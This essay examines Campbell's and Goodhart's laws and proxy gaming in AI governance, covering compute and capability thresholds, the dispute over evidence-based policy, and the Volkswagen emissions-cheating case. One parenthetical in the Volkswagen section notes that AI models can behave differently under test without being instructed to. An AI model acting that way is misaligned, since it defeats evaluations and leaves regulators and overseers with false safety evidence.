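# Campbell's Law and Safety Metrics in AI Governance

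## Campbell's law and governance by trial and error

The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell proposed Campbell's law in the 1970s. He wrote that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure people come under to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. An indicator is a number or rating that people use as a sign of something harder to observe, as schools use exam scores as a sign of learning. It becomes a target when someone attaches rewards, penalties, permits or reputation to it.

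Campbell's law matters for AI governance because regulators and AI companies now base decisions on many metrics, including models' test scores, incident counts and the amount of computation used in training. Rules for a technology that changes this fast will often be wrong at first, so one common approach is to start with modest rules and correct them as results come in. This works only if the people correcting the rules can tell when something has gone wrong, and they mostly have to rely on these metrics to do so.

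### Campbell's two laws

*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) is mainly about how to find out whether social programmes work, including how to randomise, what to do when participants drop out, and why administrators resist evaluation. The law comes late in the paper. Campbell writes of "pessimistic laws", in the plural, and says only that they hold in the United States. They describe two effects, either of which can happen without the other. The first is that an indicator under pressure stops being accurate. The second is that people change how they do the work, usually for the worse, to improve the number.

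Campbell's evidence for the first law is a comparison of vote counts and census figures from Chicago. Officials there took elaborate precautions against voting fraud, while the census had few precautions, and those were easy to evade. Yet people in the region distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had always decided jobs, money and power, so people had always worked to corrupt them. Until recently, hardly anyone had used census data to make political decisions, and for decades politicians had neglected even their constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each census. Campbell gives no error rate for either figure, so the comparison rests on their reputations.

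Police clearance rates show both laws at work. The clearance rate is the proportion of crimes that the police solve, and some American police departments came under heavy pressure when theirs was low. Drawing on the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell describes two responses. The simpler was to leave some citizens' complaints unrecorded, or to record them only after solving them. If a department receives 100 burglary complaints and solves 20, its clearance rate is 20 percent. If it doesn't record 20 of the unsolved complaints, the rate rises to 25 percent, or 20 out of 80. Outsiders cannot easily check this because no independent record of the complaints exists.

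The second response relied on plea-bargaining, in which a prosecutor and a defendant agree on a charge and a punishment without a trial. A burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries, since each confession cleared a case. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. This practice distorts justice as well as the clearance figures, because the burglar who confesses to the most crimes gets the shortest sentence, and after a false confession the police no longer have a reason to look for the real culprit.

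In a "performance contracting" experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil's achievement test score rose. They turned out to be teaching the answers to particular questions on the final test. They argued that the contract defined the goal as a higher score on that test, which they had delivered. Campbell's comment on the case distinguishes the two laws. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that once scores become the goal, they lose that value and the teaching suffers too.

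Campbell's Soviet example is the clearest case of the second law without the first. Planners had found several figures useful for summing up a factory's output, including total weight and number of items. But a nail factory would make its largest nails when the official goal was weight, and its smallest when the goal was number of items. The factory could report its output accurately and still produce the wrong nails. In another of his examples, the staff of an employment office hurried through interviews when managers judged them by cases handled. When managers counted placements instead, the staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

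The term "gaming" therefore has to cover more than fraud. It means improving an indicator while what it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. Both the police who hid complaints and the nail factory were gaming their indicators.

Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", and he picked cases in which things went wrong. He also lists the American cost-of-living index among the indicators that seem relatively immune to distortion, even though it already had an established role in government decisions when he wrote. So heavy use does not inevitably distort an indicator. The laws describe a pressure towards distortion, and how much damage it does depends on who produces the figure, who can check it and what they stand to gain.

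### Goodhart's and Strathern's versions

The economist Charles Goodhart reached a similar idea from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation looked for a more immediate target to guide policy. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had until then had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975, many of those relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he meant it as a humorous, throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

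The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a study of the growth of auditing in British universities. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, note that the sentence referred to examination performance, which is similar to the test scores in the Texarkana case.

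The three statements differ in ways that matter for regulators. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities. It can fail with no dishonesty anywhere, and he makes no claim that anyone's work gets worse. Strathern's is about the measure, and it works like a switch: before the target the measure is good, afterwards it is not. Campbell's is a matter of degree, since more use brings more pressure, and only his wording includes damage to the activity itself. (Strathern's paper does argue that audit endangers the institutions under audit, which is very close to Campbell's second law. The famous sentence leaves that out.)

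Goodhart also considers the regulator's motives, which Campbell's summary leaves out. He argues that authorities often want to show that they have met the targets they set. They may therefore ignore manipulation by the people they regulate, even when they notice it, because the false figure lets them claim success.

### Four ways a proxy fails

"Goodhart's law" has since become a label for several different things, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) tried to separate in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their model, a regulator has a true goal, *G*, that it cannot observe directly. It sees only a measurable proxy, *M*, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold. The relationship between *M* and *G* can then collapse in four ways.

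**Regressional.** The proxy is the goal plus noise, *M* = *G* + noise, so selecting for a high *M* also selects for high noise. Suppose an employer hires the top scorer on a one-off aptitude test. If ability and luck vary equally among candidates and both are normally distributed, a candidate who scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points above average in ability. The employer still does better than by hiring at random, but not as well as the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

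**Extremal** failure occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions fails in extreme ones. A wind gauge may read correctly on most days but too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so someone who relies on it will underestimate the most damaging storms.

In the **causal** form, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship between a metric and the outcome it predicts. Suppose a developer studies wind speeds, finds a windy valley and fills it with windmills. The windmills slow the wind, so the old measurements no longer predict how much power the valley will yield, even though the developer had understood them correctly.

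In adversarial cases, other people with their own goals respond to the regulator's choice of proxy. The standard example is a story from colonial India, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in the adversarial group. Within it, they link the law most closely to cases in which people exploit a metric for ends they already had, and they treat incentives that the regulator creates, as with the cobras, separately. That seems too narrow for Campbell's own examples. The Texarkana contractors had no interest in test scores until the contract paid them for higher ones, so their case belongs with that of the cobra breeders. Manheim and Garrabrant do concede that their categories do not match what the original writers discussed.

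The division is still useful because three of the four failures can happen without an adversary. A regulator who finds that a once-reliable proxy has stopped working therefore cannot conclude from this alone that anyone has cheated.

### Governing by small steps

The other half of the problem is a style of government that relies heavily on indicators. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic description of it in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), using the example of an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The administrator could list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, work out how much of each is worth how much of the others, set out every possible policy, and pick the one that achieves the most. Alternatively, the administrator could aim at something simple, such as level prices, allow for a few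 other goals, and disregard the rest for now.

Lindblom called the first approach the root method and the second the branch method, or "successive limited comparisons". According to the teaching notes in the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, an administrator using the root method clarifies values separately from analyzing policies, and usually beforehand. Under the branch method, the administrator does both together by comparing actual policies.

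The case for the branch method rests on the limits of what anyone can know. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) cites an American federal budget of 70 billion dollars, set out in a 2,000-page document, with many thousands more pages of committee hearings. No person or committee could make all the comparisons needed for a full overview. Officials therefore consider only policies slightly different from the present one, compare them only where they differ, and treat each choice as one in a series. They also openly ignore important consequences, which Lindblom thought tolerable as long as somebody else attends to them. For example, a new highway programme might reduce church attendance. The road planners will not consider this, but years later the clergy will notice the decline and respond.

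Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism dead yet flourishing*, finds that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has grown stronger since 1959. Lindblom's alternative, incrementalism, has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but its main elements are thriving in many applied fields.

Incremental governance, as the term is used here, means governing by small, reversible steps and correcting them as their results become known. It runs on a feedback loop, a cycle of acting, measuring the result and adjusting the next action. Suppose a city council wants fewer unsolved burglaries:

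1. **Act.** The council pays for more detectives.
2. **Measure.** A year later it asks the police for the clearance rate.
3. **Interpret.** The rate has gone up from 20 to 25 percent, and the council concludes that the detectives are solving more burglaries.
4. **Adjust.** It hires still more detectives and takes the money from street patrols.
5. **Repeat.** Next year's clearance rate will decide next year's budget.

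A false indicator enters at the second step. Suppose the detectives solved no extra burglaries, and the whole rise came from leaving complaints unrecorded. The council then reasons soundly at steps three and four but reaches the wrong conclusion.

The loop exists to catch errors at the first step. If the detectives are useless and the figures are honest, the clearance rate stays flat and the council tries something else, but if the figures are false, the council never learns that it should. The fifth step makes this worse. More police money now depends on the clearance rate than a year before, so by Campbell's first law the next figure deserves less trust than the last one, though the council will probably trust it more after two years of good figures. Campbell's second law also applies, because detectives who spend their days collecting confessions are no longer doing the job the council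 hired them for.

Lindblom saw part of this danger. In his 1961 paper, he lists among the difficulties of dividing up a large decision that subordinates misrepresent facts to their superiors, often on purpose. He counts this against comprehensive planning, but it damages incremental planning at least as much. In a footnote, he suggests that when officials discover their objectives only by choosing, the rationality of a decision depends mainly on how accurately they predict its outcome. Officials who learn about outcomes from a corrupted indicator have no good way to improve those predictions.

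Lindblom's answer would presumably be the clergy, or someone like them. *Assessing incrementalism* (Pal, 2011) summarises his view as the belief that every important interest has a watchdog. Burglary victims, for example, know that nobody solved their case, whatever the clearance rate, and they can complain to the council. This is a real safeguard when harm is frequent and its victims can see where it came from, but a weak one when harm is rare or stays invisible until it is very large.

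### Gamed, aged or poor from the start

An indicator can be wrong without anyone having gamed it. Some indicators were never good. Campbell notes that the census missed many young black men at a time when politicians hardly used it, so its use cannot have caused the error. Other indicators were once good but no longer track what they used to because the world has changed. Gaming, by contrast, happens when someone notices that a decision depends on an indicator and finds a way to move the number.

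The three can look the same from the outside, but Goodhart's monetary targets show how to begin telling them apart. An oil shock, a sharp rise in inflation and a property boom and bust hit in 1973 and 1974, so the old relationships could be expected to weaken somewhat through ageing alone. But Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. Since all the measures went through the same shocks, the extra damage to the targeted ones suggests that targeting caused it.

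Even that comparison needs care, because the banks had picked the measures with the steadiest record. Such a record is partly luck, so those measures were likely to become less steady anyway, which is the regressional effect again. Luck can explain why a chosen measure drops back to the level of the others, but not why it ends up worse than they are. If targeting did do the damage, it may have done so without anyone gaming the measures, because relying on a relationship can itself weaken it.

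Evidence of gaming in particular has to come from elsewhere. One sign is timing, because gaming should begin when stakes are attached to the indicator. Another is the direction of the errors, which favour whoever produces the indicator if it is gamed but can go either way if it is only ageing. President Nixon's well-publicised crackdown on crime shows both signs. Campbell cites studies that found its main effect was to corrupt the crime figures, as police recorded fewer offences and moved others into less serious categories. The best evidence comes from discovering how the indicator was gamed, as an outside evaluator did in Texarkana.

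An indicator can also become corrupted once it is used to judge performance. During the Vietnam War, American and South Vietnamese estimates of enemy casualties were unbelievably high, so the military replaced them with the "body count", which included only the bodies that the enemy left on the battlefield. Its designers accepted that it would be too low but preferred it because it could be checked. Then commanders began to judge battalions by it, and soldiers acquired a new goal of having bodies to count. Campbell blames that goal for Lieutenant William Calley's part in the massacre of civilians at My Lai, which is a lot to attribute to one statistic. Still, the case shows that a measure introduced to replace an unreliable one can itself be corrupted.

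The right repair for a failing indicator depends on why it fails. A regulator can replace an indicator that was always poor, and can recalibrate one that has aged by re-estimating how it relates to what it is meant to measure. Recalibrating a gamed indicator achieves little, because the people who learned to game the old version have the same incentive to game the new one. The regulator has to change that incentive or change who does the measuring. Campbell's own suggestions, such as using outside evaluators, take this approach.

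## Why AI governance relies on numbers

People who write rules for AI generally know that indicators can mislead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". A threshold, as the report uses the term, is a rule that puts extra duties on whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. Most of the reasons for accepting imperfect thresholds are older than AI.

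### Numbers as an answer to distrust

In his influential book *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that strict calculation is more often a sign of weakness, and that professions adopt it when outsiders will not trust their judgement. This contrasts with the common view that officials and social scientists quantify to be like physicists, or that experts use numbers to take power.

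Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, uses income tax as an example. A government could ask people to contribute their fair share, but they would dwell on their hardships and the good they already do. It could let experts decide what each person owes, and these "accountant-kings" might do better than the tax code. But their decisions would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. So the authorities write detailed rules, accountants find loopholes, and the authorities write more rules. Porter finds it almost unimaginable to tax people without such rules, even though the loopholes are well known.

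The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, developed cost-benefit analysis under similar pressure. From 1936, the law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts, so they rarely examined its calculations closely. Electricity companies opposed to public dams and railways opposed to public canals sent people to hearings to attack the Corps's figures. They seldom won, but they forced the Corps to explain its methods in detail.

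Then the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, fought over which should build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice depend on whether the dam would do more for flood control or for irrigation. Each agency measured the benefits in its own way, and they reached contradictory answers. The fight lasted more than a decade, and uniform methods came to look like the only way to avoid another one.

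An AI regulator is in much the same position as the Corps. It has few specialists, the companies it oversees have far more money and technical staff, and any decision against one of them will look like favouritism to somebody. A published number lets the regulator reply that it treated everyone alike. But as the Kings River fight showed, this works only if everyone has to calculate the number the same way.

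Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, studied auditing and found that governments had moved from direct control towards supervising organisations that control themselves. According to LSE, this shift led to quantitative performance measures meant to make organisations "auditable". If so, a measure can become standard because it is easy to inspect, whether or not it tracks anything important. AI companies' safety frameworks are prone to the same problem, since each company sets its own limits and outsiders then need something to check.

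Power accepted in The Independent, on the day his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* came out, that business and the public sector both tend towards fraud and waste without strict external oversight, so he was not against auditing itself. In *The audit society*, Power (2000) also conceded that many of his claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers had yet to show that auditing was growing outside Britain too. His account is therefore a plausible but not an established explanation of what is happening in AI.

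### Why a crude rule can be the better one

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer compared two rules for motorists, "Speed Limit 55" and "drive safely". *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how proxies fail in technology law, uses his contrast to explain why lawmakers should often rely on proxies. The speed limit forbids some safe driving, such as 60 miles per hour on an empty, dry road, and allows some dangerous driving, such as 50 in thick fog. In principle, "drive safely" avoids both problems. But drivers cannot know in advance what a police officer will consider safe, and two officers may treat the same driving differently.

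Suppose 100 drivers pass a checkpoint, and officers would misjudge 10 of them by enforcing a speed limit but 20 by applying "drive safely", through haste, inexperience or prejudice. The crude speed limit then leads to fewer mistakes, even though its wording is further from the law's purpose.

A speed limit also holds up well under Campbell's law because the police measure drivers' speed with their own equipment. A law that asked drivers to report their own top speeds would be just as clear but almost worthless. This is a problem for anyone who uses Schauer's argument to defend AI thresholds, since developers often do the measuring themselves.

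Rules without numbers can still rely on proxies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union gamed this wording with a missile system that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, which did not count as being in orbit. In 2011, Nevada passed a law that defined driverless cars as vehicles using "artificial intelligence", sensors and satellite positioning to drive themselves. This definition was a poor proxy from the start because it accidentally covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it.

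Some laws don't use a proxy. The Sherman Antitrust Act makes contracts "in restraint of trade" illegal, and it has worked well enough, but American courts have had since 1890 to decide what those words cover. An AI company that wants to know its duties before it trains its next model cannot wait that long.

### What AI laws count

Several governments use training compute, the amount of arithmetic done to train a model, to decide which models fall under their strictest rules.

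| Law | Indicator |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, alongside other criteria |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | How often hiring software selects each sex and racial group, relative to the group it selects most |

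None of these figures measures safety. By contrast, the American limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, applies to the hazard itself, which a laboratory can measure before a product goes on sale. Nobody knows how to measure the danger of an AI model that directly, so lawmakers have to count something else.

Bommasani and colleagues sort the candidate measures into four groups: facts about the developer, such as its number of employees; the resources used to build the model, including compute; the model's results in tests; and its impact, such as how many people use it. They advise lawmakers to start from the purpose of the rule. If the aim is to prevent the misuse of dangerous abilities, for example, the obvious measure is the model's results in tests of those abilities.

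Lawmakers choosing a metric have to consider when the figure will be available, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but it gets test results only once the model exists, and the effects on society appear only after release. A rule about training data does little good if the developer learns after release that the rule applied. The indicators closest to actual harm therefore tend to arrive too late to trigger some duties.

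Compute does better on timing, and it is easy to use. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that it may work as a first filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look, but should not be used alone. Such a filter is most useful where expertise is scarce. Some commenters on their draft doubted that California's government had the technical knowledge to regulate AI, and a filter saves its experts from examining every model. A shared unit also makes laws easier to compare. A company can see at once that the European threshold is a tenth of the Californian one, whereas lawyers would need time to compare "dangerous" in one language with "high-risk" in another.

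California passed SB 53 about three months after the report appeared. The law uses two figures, compute and the developer's revenue. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against generic thresholds based on facts about the developer, because a small company can build an influential model, but they accepted that revenue could be used to spare start-ups the cost of compliance. Both figures are easy to know early and fairly hard to dispute, which probably explains their appeal better than any close connection with danger.

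Demand for a single clear answer also comes from outside legislatures. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology that criticises this tendency, observes that regulators want definite thresholds, policymakers want indicators they can interpret, and organisations choosing between AI tools want comparable ratings. The EU has tried to leave some room for judgement. Its regulator can consider other evidence, including whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model below the numerical limits.

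### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

Developers have mostly settled on a different indicator for their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains why. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In principle, the most direct approach would be a risk threshold, which sets a maximum acceptable likelihood and severity of harm, but nobody can yet calculate those figures reliably for AI. Nuclear engineers can often base their estimates on components' past failure rates. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that estimates for frontier AI are more qualitative, and that where numbers exist, they often come from asking experts. A threshold could instead be set on compute, which is easy to measure but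 only loosely related to what a model can do. A capability threshold is a compromise, since capability is a better proxy for risk than compute is and is easier to measure than risk itself.

Measurement also lets a company commit in advance to adding stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of ability. The company then doesn't have to wait for a disaster to add safeguards, or pay for them years before a model needs them.

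The members' thresholds for biological weapons all depend, with some variation, on whether the model would significantly help people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or use such a weapon, compared with the other resources they have. Test scores help to answer this, but the thresholds are stated in words, and the developer has to judge what "significantly" means. In May 2025, the companies also used different baselines. Anthropic compared its models with online resources from 2023 and OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon used whatever research and tools were public at the time. Two companies could therefore get identical test results and reach different conclusions, much like the two agencies on the Kings River.

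The Frontier Model Forum admits that the subjectivity of capability thresholds makes it harder to compare organisations. Its members also have an interest in the outcome, because they write the thresholds, run most of the tests and interpret the results. Their case against relying on compute may still be right, but outsiders can check a capability threshold only if they have access to the model and agree with the company on what counts as significant.

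### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The choice of indicators is linked to a dispute about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy should rest on the best available evidence. Because the science of evaluating AI is immature, they count modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harms already observed. They also recommend policies that generate evidence, such as incident reporting and third-party testing.

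In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell responded to the wider movement for evidence-based policy. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but they object to delaying regulation until the evidence meets a high standard, which they believe leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They point out that opponents of regulating tobacco and fossil fuels used calls for better evidence to delay action. They think AI regulation should first help people identify and study the risks.

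Despite their dispute, both sides accept action on harms that nobody has yet observed, and both want governments to produce more evidence. They differ mostly in what they worry about when evidence is limited. Bommasani and colleagues want targeted measures that weigh risks against the benefits of innovation, while Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell worry more about who gains from the delay.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell seem to have the stronger argument on that point, because a demand for evidence easily becomes a demand for numbers, many of which AI companies hold. Suppose a government will act only on recorded incidents, but no one has to record them. The count stays near zero however many incidents occur, and the government takes this as a reason to do nothing. Governments therefore have to require reporting before they can get the evidence that would justify stricter rules.

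### The case against discretion

The strongest argument for numbers is that without them, officials may treat people unequally. In an interview with Florin in *The Greatest Number*, Porter describes a welfare system in which a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. They may respond most to the suffering of people near to them, and applicants they see as different do especially badly. This can happen without any ill will. If the office keeps no figures, the applicants who lose out will also find it very hard to prove that they were treated worse than others.

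An official free to decide which AI models are too dangerous might favour a domestic company, a politically useful one, or the one whose engineers explain themselves best. If the decision doesn't depend on a number, companies will put the pressure that Campbell described on the official instead.

Without counting, failures can also go unnoticed. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes Britain's "mad cow" epidemic largely to government complacency, including the failure to create a database of affected cattle and herds. *The Costs of Accountability* (The American Interest, 2015) attacks the culture of metrics but grants that decisions based on standardised measurement are often better than those based on personal experience and expertise.

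But numbers can hide discretion as well as limit it. Porter thinks accountants make many judgements that look like routine calculation, and the Corps had to choose an interest rate before it could compare a dam's costs with its benefits. The railways and electricity companies could at least make the Corps explain that choice in public. The case that numbers are fairer than discretion is strongest when outsiders can examine the inputs in this way, and much weaker when a company supplies both the figure and the only account of how it was calculated.

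## Volkswagen and the diesel emissions test

From model year 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that it had programmed to meet the legal limit on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory and exceed it on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the total at about 590,000 cars. In normal driving, those with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the limit, and those with 3.0-litre engines up to nine times. Volkswagen later admitted the main facts in a criminal case, so readers can follow the whole cycle, from the setting of the target to the gaming, its discovery and the repair.

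### The limit and the test

Nitrogen oxides, or NOx, are exhaust gases that contribute to ozone and fine particles in the air, and exposure to these pollutants is linked to asthma attacks and other respiratory illness. According to EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations*, the American limit for diesel cars in the mid-1990s was 1.25 grams per mile. Under the rules that replaced it, Volkswagen's Jetta had to meet a limit of 0.07. At 40 times that limit, a car emits 2.8 grams per mile, more than twice what the old rules allowed. (The EPA cautions that the two sets of rules are hard to compare directly, partly because they let manufacturers average emissions.)

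A manufacturer could not sell a car without a certificate from the EPA, and California issued its own. To get one, the manufacturer had to submit test results and describe every device that could change how the emission controls worked. In the test, the car stays in place while its wheels turn on a set of rollers called a dynamometer. It follows a fixed sequence of speeds, called a drive cycle, while instruments measure the exhaust.

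The EPA published these cycles, so every manufacturer faced the same test and results were comparable. But manufacturers also knew in advance exactly what the test would look like.

### Software for two kinds of driving

Volkswagen's statement of facts, part of its 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department, traces the fraud to 2006. Engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, and their supervisors realised that they could not meet the new emissions limit with a car that enough Americans would buy. They decided to use software to cheat the test, an idea borrowed from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. One engineer warned colleagues by email that Audi's version was pure "cycle-beating" and could not be used in that form. Other engineers objected that autumn, but in November a supervisor told employees at a meeting to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

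The software checked whether the car's movements matched one of the standard drive cycles. If they did, the car ran in a mode that met the limit. Otherwise it ran in a second mode, with much weaker emission controls.

Volkswagen's 3.0-litre cars cleaned their exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a solution of urea and water, and they injected less of it outside the test. Volkswagen could therefore offer buyers a smaller AdBlue tank, which left more room in the boot, and longer intervals between services. But the cars also emitted more NOx on the road, which people nearby breathed in.

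In 2012, parts began to fail in some of the 2.0-litre cars. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They kept the software but changed it so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, since drivers don't turn the wheel during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already on the road through a software update, and told customers and regulators that the update was meant to improve the cars.

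This is Campbell's second law as well as his first. The test results became false, and skilled engineers spent years on telling rollers from roads when they could have been working on cleaner exhaust. (AI models can also behave differently under test, and Issues in Science and Technology points out that they can do so without anyone instructing them to.)

### Three cars and a portable instrument

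Researchers exposed the fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research organisation, knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, it wanted to test diesels sold under the stricter American limit to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who had proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options. The final award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

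The engineers used a portable emissions measurement system, which analyses a car's exhaust as it drives. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) drove three cars over five Californian routes, including highways, city streets and a mountain road. California's regulator also ran two of the cars through the official test in its laboratory.

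| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the official test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Less than half the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, car B averaged six times the emissions limit. It stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady highway speed with cruise control on, so it might have passed a short road test in easy conditions.

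Several innocent explanations fit the results badly. None of the cars showed a fault code, and all had done fewer than 15,000 miles, so worn-out parts were unlikely. The road tests also began with warm engines, which should have made their results look better than those of the laboratory test, which includes a cold start, when NOx is usually higher. Thompson and colleagues found that car A emitted more NOx while cleaning its soot filter, but the increase was between 19 and 90 percent, far too small to explain an excess of at least fifteen times.

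Still, the measurements could not show why the emissions were high, and Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions about cars other than the three they tested. They submitted their report in May 2014, about eight years after Volkswagen chose to cheat and more than five years after it began selling cars with the software.

### Fifteen months of false explanations

The California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, coordinated with the EPA and began asking Volkswagen about the results. Volkswagen set up a task force to respond. Company supervisors decided to appear cooperative while hiding the software, and employees blamed the results on driving patterns and technical problems.

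Audi misled the Board even after the Board had become suspicious. In January 2015, the Board refused to approve Audi's 2016 cars with 3.0-litre engines until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. In March, Audi employees falsely said in a presentation that the cars did not have it. The Board approved the cars the next day, apparently because of that assurance.

A threat to refuse certificates for Volkswagen's other 2016 diesels seems to have broken the deadlock. For a meeting with the Board on August 19, 2015, supervisors approved a script that would have kept the software secret. An employee ignored it and told the regulators that some cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer. Two weeks later Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating in the 2.0-litre cars.

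The authorities made the case public on September 18. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the university and the ICCT with raising the first questions. Its count of about 482,000 cars includes only those with the smaller engines. In November, the EPA accused Volkswagen over the 3.0-litre cars as well. The company denied the accusation the same day but conceded it about two weeks later.

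The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* sets out the penalties agreed in January 2017: $2.8 billion for the crimes and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. These came on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. Volkswagen also had to accept an outside monitor and test its cars on the road with the same type of portable instrument that had been used to catch it. The EPA had already added checks for software that cheats emissions tests to its oversight of all manufacturers. In September 2017, the EPA and California rejected a fix Volkswagen had proposed for some Passats, and they were still approving modifications in 2018.

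### What made the repair possible

A gram of NOx is the same in a laboratory as on the road. Volkswagen could argue about why the readings were high, but it could hardly dispute what "emissions" meant. In the Texarkana contract, by contrast, the contractors could claim that a higher test score was the goal.

The researchers could also measure emissions independently, using a portable analyser and a car. They didn't need Volkswagen's data, its software or its opinion of what counted as a significant excess, and the project was relatively inexpensive.

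But the measurement alone did not stop the fraud. Volkswagen kept giving false explanations for fifteen months after the report, until regulators used their legal power to keep its new cars off the market. The same regulators could then impose penalties large enough to matter to Volkswagen.

Even with all of this in place, the discovery depended a good deal on luck. Regulators had the power to refuse certificates throughout, but the cheating lasted for years. It came to light because an organisation testing cars for another purpose happened to choose two Volkswagens. An independent instrument has to be used regularly to protect the public.

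### Legal ways to do well in a test

Volkswagen broke the law, but a carmaker can also legally do better in a test than on the road. It might tune an engine to be most efficient at the speeds used in the test, so that drivers who travel at other speeds would benefit less. This is still gaming to the extent that only the official figure improves.

European figures for carbon dioxide (CO2) suggest how large such effects can be. The EU limits the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured in the laboratory. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), an ICCT report, shows that new cars emitted 4 percent more CO2 on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 37 percent more by 2016.

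A test that was merely unrealistic would produce a fairly steady gap. Instead, the gap grew about ninefold under the same test procedure, always in the manufacturers' favour, which suggests gaming. This isn't proof, because changes in traffic or in how people drive could also have widened the gap. The average also can't show what each carmaker did or whether any acted illegally.

The EU adopted its CO2 limits for new cars in 2009. Between then and 2020, the cars' official emissions fell by 26 percent, but their real emissions fell by only 12 percent. A government relying on the official figures would have thought its policy more than twice as effective as it was.

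### Europe takes the measurements outside

Europe had begun preparing road tests for NOx before the Volkswagen scandal broke. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 modern diesel cars, covering 6,400 kilometres. Most of the European data came from members of a European Commission working group that was already adding road tests to the approval process for new cars. By 2017, Europe limited how far on-road emissions of air pollutants such as NOx could exceed the official standard. In CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), the ICCT's Peter Mock called for a similar limit for CO2, which had none.

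For CO2, the EU instead introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017. According to the European Commission, national authorities must also check the official values by testing cars already in use, and new cars have had to carry fuel consumption meters since 2021. The European Environment Agency publishes the results, and its latest data cover about 9 million cars.

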